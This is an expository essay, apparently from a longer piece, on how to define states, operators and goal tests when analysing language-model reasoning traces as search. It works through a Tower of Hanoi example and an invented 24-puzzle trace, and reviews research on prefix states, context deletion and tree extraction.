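# Identifying states and operators in natural-language reasoning

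## What a search needs, and a short reasoning trace to test it on

In artificial intelligence and the psychology of thinking, search is a way of solving a problem by moving from one possible situation to another until one of them is a solution. *Problem Solving as Search*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes this narrower sense, in which the solver only computes on a representation of the problem, from everyday searches, such as a robot looking for keys under the cushions or a person querying a web search engine. Search is necessary because a problem usually comes with a description that lets a solver recognize a solution, but not a method for producing one.

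Language models trained to reason write long texts before they answer. Readers often describe these texts as search because the model writes down an attempt, drops it, returns to an earlier point and tries another. But a search in the technical sense has definite parts, and ordinary prose doesn't show which sentence belongs to which part. Anyone who calls the text a search has to assign the sentences to parts, and there is more than one way to do it.

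The choice matters because whether a model's reasoning is search bears on whether the model should count as an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) reserves that word for systems that search internally for whatever scores well on an objective represented inside them.

### The parts of a search

A search problem is defined by an initial state, operators, and a goal test. Operators are the actions that turn one state into another, and the goal test is a rule for deciding whether a state solves the problem. A search also needs a strategy for choosing what to try next.

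Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, writes the problem as a triple (s₀, O, G). Let S be the set of all states. Then:

- s₀ ∈ S is the initial state;
- O: S → 2^S is the successor function, which takes a state to the set of states one step away (2^S stands for the set of all subsets of S);
- G: S → {True, False} is the goal test.

Applying O to s₀, then to each result, and so on, generates a tree. For most problems of interest, the tree is far too big to store, but the triple defines it implicitly.

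In a maze, the states are locations, the operators are steps along open corridors, and the goal test checks whether the current location is the exit. In the Tower of Hanoi, three discs of different sizes start on the first of three pegs, and the player has to move them all to the third peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. If the pegs are A, B and C, a state can be written as three letters giving the pegs of the small, medium and large discs, in that order. The initial state is AAA, and G is true only of CCC. *Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) describes an operator by what must hold before it applies and by what it changes. In this puzzle, a disc must be on top of its peg and smaller than any disc on the peg it is going to, and the move changes that disc's location. So O(AAA) = {BAA, CAA}, since only the small disc can move. From CAA, the small disc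 can go to A or B and the medium disc can go to B, so O(CAA) = {AAA, BAA, CBA}. The whole space has 3³ = 27 states, and the shortest route from AAA to CCC takes seven moves.

*State Spaces*, from the same textbook, gives a usable criterion for what belongs in a state: all the information necessary to predict what an action will do and to decide whether the goal has been reached. In one of its examples, a video game agent moves around a grid, burns a unit of fuel at each step and has to collect four coins. The agent's position alone doesn't determine what happens next, because the tank may be empty. The state therefore needs the position, the fuel level and a record of which coins the agent has collected. In another example, about a robot that delivers parcels, the state can leave out the colour of the floor.

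Sharon's O returns successor states without naming the moves that lead to them, while *State Spaces* lists the actions available in each state and adds a function from a state and an action to a new state. This difference matters little for a maze, but it matters more for prose. An analyst who calls a sentence an operator needs to say which action the sentence performs and under what conditions that action is available, and a list of successive states does not contain that information.

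A search also needs a strategy for choosing which path to pursue. *Uninformed Search Strategies* notes that the problem determines the graph, the start and the goal, but not this choice. *A Generic Searching Algorithm* describes the search as a loop. The solver keeps a collection of paths, called the frontier, which at first holds only the start. It removes one path and applies the goal test to the path's last state. If the test succeeds, the search ends. Otherwise, the solver adds every one-step extension of that path to the frontier and repeats the process. Strategies differ in which path they remove. Depth-first search always removes the newest path, and breadth-first search always removes the oldest.

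Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who built much of the psychology of problem solving on this scheme, describe the same freedom from the solver's side. *Human Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1971), an article based on the last chapter of their book of that name, splits it into two choices: which state to proceed from, and which operator to apply there. People usually continue from their current state. Leaving it to continue from one visited earlier is backtracking. Both choices can draw on evaluations, such as a sense of getting warmer. An evaluation function is a rule that ranks states by how promising they are. It is easy to confuse with a goal test, but a state can rank high without solving the problem. Sharon notes that some published methods for making language models search confuse the two.

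This list of parts deliberately omits dead ends. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Newell and Simon solve the equation AX + B = CX + D by subtracting CX from both sides, then B, then dividing by A − C. Each step modifies the previous expression, guided by how it differs from the desired form X = E. They count this as search, with a tree that has exactly one branch at every node, and admit that the example may look pathological. If they are right, a reasoning trace with no abandoned attempts could still be a search. False starts, which lead readers to call a trace a search, are poor evidence either way until someone has identified the states, the operators and the test.

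### The task and the solver's version of it

A problem's states depend on how the solver represents it, even in the Tower of Hanoi, where they seem to be there on the table. Simon and Newell distinguish the task environment, which is the problem as an omniscient observer would describe it, from the problem space, which is how a particular solver represents the task to work on it. One task environment can support very different problem spaces. Their example is a knockout tennis tournament with 109 entrants, where the question is how to arrange the pairings to play as few matches as possible. One solver could treat every possible tree of pairings as a state and would never finish. Another could notice that each match removes one player, so any arrangement takes 108 matches, and would hardly search at all.

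Ordinary people differ in this way on simple puzzles. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, describes two solvers who heard identical instructions. Three men weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds must cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. A nine-year-old girl, whom he calls Cathy, imagined the men sailing back and forth and worked out the sequence of trips. A 60-year-old man calculated that the men weighed 400 pounds in total and the boat could carry 200 pounds per trip, so two trips would be enough. When the experimenter asked how the boat got back after the first crossing, he supposed there was a system of ropes. He came to represent the puzzle roughly as Cathy did only after the experimenter ruled out the ropes.

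VanLehn inferred Cathy's problem space from a transcript of her talking aloud, and anyone who analyses a reasoning trace is in much the same position. Apart from one opening question about the boat's limit, nearly everything she said about the puzzle used "sail" as its main verb, with the men and the boat as its nouns. He therefore gave her a single operator, sailing some passengers from one bank to the other, and states that record only who and what is on which bank. She may well have had a richer picture in mind, with weights and loads in it, but VanLehn left those out because they never appear in the transcript. He justified the omission by simplicity, subject to refutation by further experiments. Another analyst could have inferred different states from the same transcript.

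Anderson notes that the literature uses "state" for both an external situation and the solver's internal coding of it. He adds that Newell and Simon typically meant the internal coding, which is natural for people who wrote computer programs to simulate thinkers. The ambiguity does little harm with wooden discs, because an observer can compare what the solver seems to believe with what is on the pegs. When a model does arithmetic in prose, there is no physical puzzle to check. The external situation might be the text itself, or it might be a fact about the puzzle that the text describes, such as which numbers are still unused. The internal coding would be something in the network that computes the text, which a reader of the text does not see.

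### Tokens, traces and an example

A language model produces text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, written p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) in Sharon's notation. A decoding strategy uses these probabilities to select one token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats. The prefix is the prompt plus every token written up to a given point. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes between receiving a problem and giving its answer. It may contain sentences, equations, paragraphs and whole attempts at the problem, but generating it token by token does not require any of these larger units.

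A search can be written out as text with its parts labelled. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They used search programs to generate 500,000 strings, each recording a search from start to finish, and trained a small model from scratch on them. The strings explicitly include the current state, the goal state, the goal checks, the backtracking and the order of exploration, but the evaluation of states is implicit. Only about 57% of the strings reach a solution, and the rest record failed searches.

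Because the format is fixed, Gandhi and colleagues could split any two strings into their states, count the states they share and divide by the number of states in the longer list. They used this score to compare the trained model with the programs it had learned from. The overlap was highest, at 0.57, with one of the depth-first strategies and lowest, at 0.27, with one of the breadth-first ones. Making the same measurement on free prose would first require deciding what the states are.

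The trace below is free prose, or close to it. It is invented, so it is not evidence of how any model behaves, but it lets us apply rival definitions of a state and an operator to the same twelve lines. The task is to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each number once.

1. I need 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13.
2. 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
3. 4 × 4 = 16, and 16 + 10 = 26, too big.
4. Back to 4, 4 and 10: 10 + 4 = 14, and 14 + 4 = 18, too small.
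5. Start again: 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13.
6. 6 + 9 = 15, and 15 + 13 = 28, no.
7. 24 is 6 × 4.
8. So I want a 4 from 9 and 13.
9. 13 − 9 = 4.
10. The answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).
11. Check: 6 × 4 = 24.
12. Each number is used once.

The numbers and the answer come from *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which uses this puzzle to illustrate a search method. In that method, an outside program manages the search and calls a language model to propose and judge the steps.

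In this task environment, a move replaces two of the remaining numbers with the result of one arithmetic operation on them. Three moves always leave a single number, and the puzzle is solved if that number is 24. Gandhi and colleagues count the options for a move as the number of pairs times four operations, which gives 24 options for the first move, 12 for the second and 4 for the third, or 1,152 sequences in all. An observer who knows the task environment can see things that are not stated in the trace. Line 2 was a good start, because it left 4, 4 and 10, and subtracting 4 from 10 leaves 4 and 6, which multiply to 24. Yao and colleagues print this same route. In the invented trace, the position is abandoned after two other continuations fail, and line 9 repeats the subtraction from line 2 as though it were new.

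The map does not show the problem space, though. Lines 2 to 6 look like moves on the map, but lines 7 and 8 do not, because they work backward from 24 instead of combining any of the remaining numbers. They may belong to a different space, or they may be part of choosing a move.

### Three candidates for the state

Stop the trace at the end of line 5. What state is it in?

One way to define the state is as the whole prefix, which here means the prompt and all five lines, down to the last token. Sharon defines a state as the problem prompt followed by all the steps so far. *A\*-Decoding* (2025) likewise treats text generation as moving through a state space, where adding any continuation to the existing text makes a new state.

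A second answer is the partial solution, here the numbers 6, 9 and 13. Yao and colleagues speak of states as partial solutions, and for this puzzle they have the remaining numbers extracted at each node of the tree before the model proposes a next step. (Their formal notation is nonetheless the input plus all the steps so far, so one paper contains both answers.)

The third is the knowledge state, which is everything the solver has established about the problem so far. At the end of line 5 it would include the numbers 6, 9 and 13, as well as the earlier results that 13 − 9 = 4 and that two ways of continuing from 4, 4 and 10 gave 26 and 18.

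By the textbook criterion, a state must hold what is needed to predict the effect of an action and to apply the goal test. That criterion alone is not enough to choose among these candidates. If the action is one more arithmetic step, the numbers 6, 9 and 13 are enough to predict its result. If the action is the model's next token, its probabilities depend on the entire prefix, including words like "start again". To judge whether the solver has any reason to try 13 − 9 in line 9, we need to know that line 2 has already worked it out.

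## The whole text so far as the state

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning already use a definition of the state, and it is the prefix. Reinforcement learning rewards some of a model's outputs and adjusts the model to produce more like them. Its mathematics is built on the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and a rule giving the probability of each next state. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, write out this process for text, and remark that people usually leave it implicit because it is so simple. The initial state is the prompt x. An action is the next token. With ⊕ for "followed by", the transition rule is:

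P(s′ | s, a) = 1 if s′ = s ⊕ a, and 0 otherwise.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that appending a token to a text has only one possible result, so all the randomness lies in the model's choice of token. The operators also have no preconditions, since any token can follow any text, whereas most moves in the Tower of Hanoi are illegal in most positions.

### Why the prefix leaves nothing out

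The prefix trivially meets the textbook criterion for a state because it contains every earlier prefix. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the benefit as never needing information from a previous state to choose the next action.

While a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. These stored activations may well encode things that a reader can't find in the text, but they aren't an extra part of the state, because a model with fixed weights computes them from the prefix. If a program erased them and ran the same prefix through the model again, it would get the same values back, apart from rounding errors.

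This holds only for the complete prefix. If a program discards the early text but keeps the activations stored for later tokens, those activations can still carry some of the early text's content, because the network computed them while that text was present. Aghajohari and colleagues make this point about sliding-window attention, in which each token draws only on a fixed number of recent ones.

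### What the definition costs

A trace of T tokens passes through T + 1 states, counting the prompt. Each state is one token longer than the last, so no state can occur twice. Every state except the prompt has exactly one predecessor, found by deleting the last token, so the graph of all prefixes is a tree. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this tree has 125 trillion states three tokens from the prompt, whereas the three-disc Tower of Hanoi has 27 states in total.

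Backtracking can't happen in this space, because an earlier state would have to recur and the text only gets longer. Line 4 of the example begins "Back to 4, 4 and 10", the numbers available at the end of line 2, but the text now also contains the failed attempt in line 3. "Start again" in line 5 doesn't restore an earlier state either. Line 9 repeats a subtraction from line 2, but the two subtractions lead to different states.

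A recipe is also a path through this space, and so is a poem the model recites from memory. Each starts from a prompt and grows one token at a time. If calling a reasoning trace a search means only that it is such a path, then the claim is true of every text a model could produce and doesn't distinguish search from any other kind of text generation.

Newell and Simon's solution of a linear equation is also a path without branches, but they could explain each step by comparing the equation with the desired form. A list of prefixes doesn't show whether any such comparison took place, so the lack of branches is only part of the problem.

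*RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes a related argument about training. If states merely record past actions, and the reward depends only on the finished text, then the sequence of decisions collapses into a contextual bandit, in which the learner receives a context, makes one choice (here, the entire response) and gets a reward. *CPGD* (2025) describes two widely considered formulations, one that treats each token as a separate action and one that treats the whole response as a single action. A response of 5,000 tokens can therefore count as 5,000 actions or one. This argument is about what training rewards, so it doesn't prove that the model isn't searching, but it does mean that the number of steps isn't evidence of search.

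Prefixes can still serve as the states of a real search. In beam search, a decoding method, a program keeps several unfinished texts at once, extends each one, and retains the most probable ones. This is a search because the program has alternatives and a rule for choosing among them, whereas a single trace contains only one text.

### Sharon's sequences of thoughts

Sharon, writing about the Tree of Thoughts method, builds the same kind of state from larger pieces called thoughts. A thought is a stretch of text that ends at some stopping condition, such as a line break, and its desired length is decided separately. A state is a sequence [z₀, z₁, …, zₜ], where z₀ is the problem prompt and the rest are thoughts. An operator appends another thought.

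Sharon gives two reasons for keeping the whole sequence, even though the puzzle's current position is much shorter. First, the sequence determines the position. In his example, block A starts on B, B on C, and C on the table. The first thought moves A to the table and the second moves B onto A. Applying these moves to the starting arrangement shows that B is now on A and C stands alone. Second, the model needs the sequence as input to generate the next thought.

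The first reason only works if the thoughts are legal moves. Sharon recognizes this: one of the next thoughts in his example moves A while B is still on top of it, and a validity check has to remove it. Free prose raises a further difficulty. Lines 7 and 8 of the invented trace aren't moves at all, so applying them to the remaining numbers has no defined result. The second reason is sound, but it would apply equally to a recipe. (Different sequences can also produce the same arrangement of blocks, and Sharon's definition counts them as different states.)

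Tree of Thoughts is a search because the outside program keeps the frontier and decides which sequence to extend. The model retains nothing between calls, so the program sends it a complete sequence each time. In Sharon's example, the goal is to have C on B. After discarding the illegal move, the program scores the two remaining moves by adding the number of moves so far to the model's estimate of how many are left. Moving C onto B scores 3 + 0, and moving B to the table scores 3 + 1. The program picks the move with the lower score, and a simulator confirms that the goal has been reached.

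If that choice had failed, the program could have gone back to [z₀, z₁, z₂] and tried the other move. This would be backtracking in the strict sense, even though the states are sequences of text, because the model would receive exactly the earlier sequence, with no record of the failure. A program could do the same for the invented trace by calling the model again with only lines 1 and 2, but when the model writes the trace by itself, line 3 stays in its input.

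### Whether models use the whole prefix

Keeping the failures might help, since they show what not to try. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) tested this with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on three kinds of puzzle. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges 4 to 10 blocks in three stacks. In Navigation, it crosses a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles. In Sokoban, it pushes two boxes onto marked squares.

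The model learned to write its search as a list of actions and resulting positions, followed by a final plan. It first learned to imitate searches by a conventional program, and was then rewarded, through reinforcement learning, for correct plans that took few expansions (search steps). At every step, its input included the whole list so far. The baseline was a best-first search, in which an outside program always extends the option with the best score. The same language model, with comparable training, supplied the scores, but its input contained only the current position, one possible action and the goal.

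Kang and colleagues also trained a version of the first model on the same searches with the tree marked, so that every position had a number and each expansion was labeled with the position it started from. The table gives the share of puzzles solved and the average number of expansions after reinforcement learning.

| Method | Blocks World | Navigation | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first search, local input only | 99.8%; 8.56 | 100%; 16.99 | 99.1%; 64.08 |
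| Whole trace, tree unmarked | 97.3%; 8.25 | 94.9%; 14.80 | 85.9%; 63.54 |
| Whole trace, tree marked | 100%; 7.31 | 100%; 14.28 | 89.6%; 52.82 |

Without the marks, the model solved fewer puzzles than the baseline in all three domains, though with slightly fewer expansions. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the history, because the baseline's outside program computes the result of every move without error. When Kang and colleagues prevented the marked version from writing illegal moves in Sokoban, it solved 98.9% of puzzles with 54.70 expansions, about matching the baseline's success rate while still using fewer expansions.

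The comparison between the two trace-writing models is more informative. A careful reader could usually work out the missing numbers from the unmarked text, so the marks add little information, yet they help. The unmarked model also often failed when the prefix contained everything it needed. After reinforcement learning, in 71% to 94% of its failures, depending on the puzzle, its search had found a route to the goal but it then wrote down a wrong plan. Still, this is one small model writing formulaic strings, and Kang and colleagues note that the results may not carry over to larger models or open-ended reasoning.

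*The Markovian Thinker* gives an example in ordinary prose in its appendix. A 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly answered a geometry problem with 113. A program then removed the end of its response, added the word "Wait" and made it continue. The model confirmed 113 twice. On the third continuation, it changed its answer to 15, although the correct derivation was still in its input.

### How much text a model can do without

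Aghajohari and colleagues mainly wanted to delete the early text. In their method, Delethink, a model writes about 8,000 tokens of reasoning. A program then deletes everything except the prompt, the first hundred tokens, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000 or so. The model writes another 4,000 tokens, and the program deletes again. After five rounds the model has written 24,000 tokens, and the program has deleted two-thirds of them. This changes the transition rule, because the state shrinks at each deletion. The state also now has a maximum length, so there are finitely many states, and a trace could in principle return to an earlier one.

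Models often did well under these conditions without any training for them. R1-Distill 7B, a model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1, scored 54.4% on the 2024 AIME math contest with its full context and 64.1% with Delethink. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 50.7% with its full context and 50.2% with Delethink. Part of the AIME gain probably comes from longer reasoning, since Delethink lets a model continue past the point where ordinary traces stop improving.

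How much earlier text a model can do without depends on the model and the task. With 8,000-token chunks, the R1-Distill models did about equally well whether the program carried 7,000 tokens or 1,000 into the next chunk. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a much longer native context, lost accuracy on contest mathematics and programming as the program carried fewer tokens forward. With 2,000-token chunks, the R1-Distill models almost never finished within their budget. Aghajohari and colleagues also looked for a task that would make the method fail. They chose crosswords, where deletion can remove words the solver has already found. Results were broadly comparable to full context on 7 × 7 grids but worse on 14 × 14 grids.

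A model can also learn to reason this way. On mathematics contests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Delethink matched or beat one trained with its full 24,000-token context. But the training encourages the model to restate what it needs before each deletion, so the deleted text may still have had an influence.

Equal accuracy doesn't imply equal next-token probabilities. The prefix is the exact state for predicting the next token, but something much smaller is often enough to get the answer right. Even a carryover of 1,000 tokens would hold the entire invented trace, though, so we can't determine from these experiments whether a line like line 9 depends on line 2.

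Other researchers cut text from the end to test how much reasoning the answer needs. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took correct traces from four reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, stopped each trace after every step and made the model answer. On average, the models could do without the last 61% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model and problem set. When GPT-4o mini answered from the same shortened traces, the range was 31% to 60%. These figures may overstate how much can be cut, because the study records the first step at which the answer is right, even if the model guessed. The study also keeps at least one step in every trace, so it can't show whether a model that needed only one step could have answered with none.

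*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a smaller reduction in reasoning tokens from a simpler cut. Removing the last segment eliminated 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%, while removing 67.4% of the tokens lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. But a partial trace can be worse than none. In *Broken Chains* (2026), which tested models on AIME problems under reduced token budgets, Gemini solved 67% with no reasoning and 17% with reasoning cut short.

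## The partial solution as the state

The state can instead be the partial solution, the object that the task's legal operations act on. In the Tower of Hanoi, this is the arrangement of discs, and in the 24 puzzle it is the collection of remaining numbers. These numbers alone determine which moves are legal and whether 24 can still be reached. Yao and colleagues rely on this when they have a model rate each proposed step as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", partly by whether the numbers are obviously too big or too small.

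Unlike a prefix, a partial solution can recur, so backtracking is possible, and the puzzle has only finitely many states. A recited poem isn't a path through such a space, because reciting has no legal operations that turn one partial solution into another. So the claim that a trace moves through partial solutions could be false, which makes it more informative than the claim that it moves through prefixes.

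### The example coded by its remaining numbers

In what follows, curly brackets mark a collection in which order doesn't matter but repeats do. When a line of the trace combines two available numbers, the solver moves to the resulting state. A line that combines none leaves the state alone. If a line combines numbers that the current state doesn't contain, the solver must have gone back to a state that does. These rules give the following tree for the twelve lines:

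- {4, 9, 10, 13} (line 1)
  - {4, 4, 10} (line 2)
    - {10, 16} (line 3)
      - {26} (line 3)
    - {4, 14} (line 4)
      - {18} (line 4)
  - {6, 9, 13} (line 5)
    - {13, 15} (line 6)
      - {28} (line 6)
    - {4, 6} (line 9)
      - {24} (line 10)

Ten operations connect eleven states. The tree is three levels deep below the starting numbers and has four leaves, one for each attempt.

The solver returns to an earlier state three times: from {26} to {4, 4, 10}, from {18} to the original four numbers, and from {28} to {6, 9, 13}. Line 4 marks the first return with "Back to 4, 4 and 10", and line 5 marks the second with "Start again". No phrase marks the third. Only 28 is left after line 6, but line 9 subtracts 9 from 13, so the solver must have returned somewhere in between. A program that counted phrases such as "start again" would miss this return.

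It is less certain which state the solver returns to the third time. The subtraction 13 − 9 is legal in both {6, 9, 13} and the original {4, 9, 10, 13}. The best evidence is in lines 7 and 8, where the solver wants to make a 4 from 9 and 13 to go with a 6. This makes most sense if the solver has kept the 6 from line 5 and returned to {6, 9, 13}. Neither line changes any numbers, so both are coded as having no effect, but the coder needs them to identify the state.

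Papers on this puzzle also differ on how much the state should contain. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), a paper on search algorithms for language models, includes the operations so far as well as the remaining values. Another option is to store unevaluated expressions, so that line 2 leads to "13 − 9, 4, 10". But then the coder has to decide whether line 4 adds 10 to the original 4 or to the 4 made from 13 and 9. The coder can't tell from the trace, and the choice doesn't affect what the solver can do next. Expressions do have the advantage of containing the answer. If the final state is just {24}, the coder can see that the solver succeeded but has to follow the route through the tree to find the solution, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

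### Partial solutions and partial plans

A partial solution is easily confused with a partial plan. An automated planner looks for actions that will achieve a goal, and it can search in two spaces. The University of Edinburgh's *Plan Space Search Notes* describe state-space search, in which the nodes are states of the world, and plan-space search, in which the nodes are partially specified plans and each arc refines a plan. Weld's *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning* (1994) describes refinement as gradually adding actions and constraints. Plan-space search starts from the empty plan and, according to the University of Washington's *Planning as Search 2*, ends with a plan that achieves the goal when simulated.

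A planner working on the 24 puzzle could begin with "something times something", then decide that the factors should be 6 and 4 before looking for numbers that make them. This plan chooses the last operation before the first. A list of the remaining numbers can't represent it, because the planner hasn't combined any numbers yet.

A partial plan can also leave the order of its steps unspecified. The solution to the example contains two subtractions, 10 − 4 and 13 − 9, and either can come first. In the space of remaining numbers, the two orders are separate routes to {4, 6}, one through {6, 9, 13} and the other through {4, 4, 10}, but a single partial plan covers both. *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning* compares a planner that fixes the order of steps with a closely related one that doesn't, and finds that the second planner's search space is never larger. How much time this saves depends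 on the search strategy.

### Trees extracted by a language model

Coding many long traces by hand takes too much work, so researchers use language models. For instance, *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) has GPT-5 list the moves that a model considered in a board game.

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2026) separates the tree of partial solutions from the solver's movement over it. Each parent in the tree is a direct prerequisite of its child. A second layer lists the nodes in the order the solver visits them and labels each transition as calculation, verification or backtracking. In a single graph, an edge leading backward could mean that the solver was checking a result, giving up on an approach, or repeating work it had forgotten.

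To build these layers, Zeng and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem and the trace and ask it for the tree. For the 24 puzzle, each node is an expression together with the unused numbers, and the model must merge nodes with identical descriptions. In a second prompt, they give it the finished tree and ask for the order of visits.

In the invented trace, this method should find four attempts, one of them successful. Zeng and colleagues also measure jump distance, the average number of edges between one attempted solution and the next. Here the distances are 4 (from 26 to 18), 6 (from 18 to 28) and 4 (from 28 to 24), for an average of about 4.7. They flag a trace as forgetful if a calculation leads to a leaf the solver has already reached. Line 9 repeats the subtraction in line 2 but leads to a new answer, so it doesn't make the trace forgetful.

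These measures can show differences that accuracy alone doesn't. On the 24 puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason, solved more problems than the models they were built on. Their individual attempts succeeded about as often as the base models' attempts, but the reasoning models made more attempts and more varied ones.

The evidence that the trees are right is weaker than the headline figures suggest. On 82 traces of the 24 puzzle with known trees, the extracted trees scored 0.943 out of 1 for similarity. But this score compares only the shapes of the trees, not the contents of their nodes, so a tree full of wrong numbers could get a perfect score. Zeng and colleagues also produced these traces artificially, by constructing the trees, then having Gemini 2.5 Pro write reasoning to match them, and correcting the results by hand. For MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems,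 people inspected extractions from real traces and accepted 80% or 81% of them, depending on the model that wrote the trace.

Nodes also differ on MATH-500, where each holds a subproblem and its result. The tree branches only when the solver abandons one approach for another, so all the steps within an attempt form a single chain, even if they are mathematically independent. Zeng and colleagues report far fewer distinct solutions per trace on MATH-500 than on the 24 puzzle, and attribute this to the problems usually having only one or two valid solution paths. That is plausible, but the coding rules would also lower the counts.

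### Trees updated step by step

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves less of the work to a language model. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, labels each step with one of seven operations: deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, verifying, closing a branch, confirming an answer, restating something, or none of these (as with "let me think"). It also rewrites the content of the step in a fixed notation, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" are written the same way. It is not given a summary of the state. An ordinary program takes these labels, works out which node each step is about, and updates the tree.

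Each node holds an intermediate result or hypothesis and the partial solution at that point. Li and colleagues applied the method to 11,718 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote on three kinds of task: logic puzzles from ZebraLogic about who lives in which house, the 24 Game from the running example, and planning problems from PlanBench, such as how to restack blocks.

| Task | Partial solution stored at a node | Typical shape of a failing trace |
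|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | The board with every cell placed so far | One deep chain, split at a few assumptions |
| 24 Game | The numbers still unused | A shallow fan of alternatives tried from the same start |
| PlanBench | The facts that hold after the actions taken | A single chain that rarely branches |

The program then looks for eleven types of failure, which fall into three groups:

- **Repetition:** deriving the same result again, continuing from a rejected hypothesis, repeating a check when nothing has changed, or setting the same subgoal again without having made progress on it.
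- **Underthinking:** abandoning a hypothesis that could still succeed, dropping an achievable subgoal, or searching on with a correct solution already in hand.
- **Unsupported deduction:** committing to an answer that the task or earlier results contradict, deriving something those results don't permit, rejecting a workable hypothesis for a false reason, or recording the wrong outcome of a check.

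Many of these depend on the partial solution, because the program uses it to calculate whether a correct answer is still reachable. In line 5 of the invented trace, the solver gives up on {4, 4, 10}, from which 24 is still reachable, but the last position it tried there was {18}, from which 24 isn't reachable. The test for abandonment applies to the node that a step leaves, so the solver has quit too early if that node is {4, 4, 10}, but the retreat is justified if it is {18}.

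On 120 labelled traces with almost 47,000 steps, the language model chose an acceptable operation for at least 89% of steps on every task. It recovered the exact content, which determines what goes into the nodes, for only 78% to 85% of the steps that had content. Li and colleagues developed the method on these same traces, so it may do worse on others.

Four researchers then reviewed a sample of the failures that the program had flagged. They confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions and 64% of the repetitions, but only 32% of the abandoned hypotheses and subgoals. Flagging words such as "alternatively" did slightly worse at detecting abandonment, at 27%. The text rarely shows whether an abandoned branch was still workable, so Li and colleagues also gave the reviewers the tree's record.

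Silent returns like the one in the invented trace also occur in these data. Only a quarter of the steps at which ARBOR found an abandonment contained such switch words. In the 24 Game, when Qwen3-8B resumed work in a branch it had rejected, it explicitly reopened the branch in 3.5% of cases. Li and colleagues also found that 31% of the failing 24 Game traces contained a correct, complete solution at some point.

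They tested whether the failures help identify traces that end in a wrong answer. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect trace gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one (0.5 is chance). With all counts adjusted for length, ARBOR scored 0.92 on the 24 Game, against 0.79 for five methods that don't track the state. The two were level on PlanBench, and ARBOR did worse on ZebraLogic, at 0.67 against 0.75. Some of its advantage on the 24 Game may come from its program's ability to calculate which positions still lead to a correct answer, which the other methods can't do.

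### Reasoning that changes no partial solution

Lines 7 and 8 of the example, which work backward from 24, are the ones that lead to the answer, but they have no effect in the eleven-state coding. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a method for solving such puzzles, puts backward steps in a separate tree. The forward tree has three levels and the backward tree has one, and a program looks for matching results between them.

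Li and colleagues put backward steps in the main tree. In one of their traces, the solver has to make 24 from 2, 2, 3 and 3 and writes, "Maybe if I can make 8 and then multiply by 3?" The program attaches this step to a node for the goal "make 8". The solver doesn't have an 8 yet, so this node is part of an unfinished plan. Their typical 24 Game tree is seven levels deep, but every legal position in the puzzle is at most three operations from the start, so the nodes can't all be positions. The tree therefore mixes partial solutions with parts of unfinished plans. This lets it include steps like lines 7 and 8, but not every edge stands for a legal operation of the puzzle.

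Proofs are harder to represent as a series of partial solutions. Suppose a solver wants to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. It might first prove that the product of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3, and only later notice that n³ − n is the product of n − 1, n and n + 1. The lemma is progress when the solver proves it, but it doesn't yet belong to any partial proof of the claim. A coder could add it to a list of proven facts, but then the state would be what the solver knows rather than an incomplete answer.

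A partial solution for an essay could be the first three paragraphs, an outline, or a rough draft of the whole, and each would allow different operations. A doctor's partial diagnosis could be a list of possible diseases, a set of test results, or one leading suspicion. Unlike the 24 puzzle, neither task has rules that determine which of these is the state.

Li and colleagues accept a version of this limit even for their own three tasks. When a task has no state that a failure type could refer to, they leave that type undefined instead of approximating it. ZebraLogic has no measures for repeated or abandoned subgoals because its trees contain no subgoals. A model solving such a puzzle could write "now I need to find out who lives in house 3", which is a subgoal in ordinary English, but the tree cannot represent it. The 24 Game has no measure for wrongly recorded checks because the program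 evaluates the expressions itself, and a wrong verdict shows up as another type of failure. On PlanBench, any step inside a rejected branch also violates an action's preconditions, so continuing from a rejected hypothesis is a special case of an impermissible derivation.

This avoids inventing numbers, but it means that the states come from the analyst's description of the task, not from the trace. It also means that a total count of failures doesn't measure quite the same thing on each task. Li and colleagues exclude mathematical proof and open-ended reasoning because their program needs verifiable answers and a finite search space. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to define the partial solutions anew for each task. Without those definitions, this kind of coding can't show whether a trace is a search.

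## What the reasoner has claimed so far as the state

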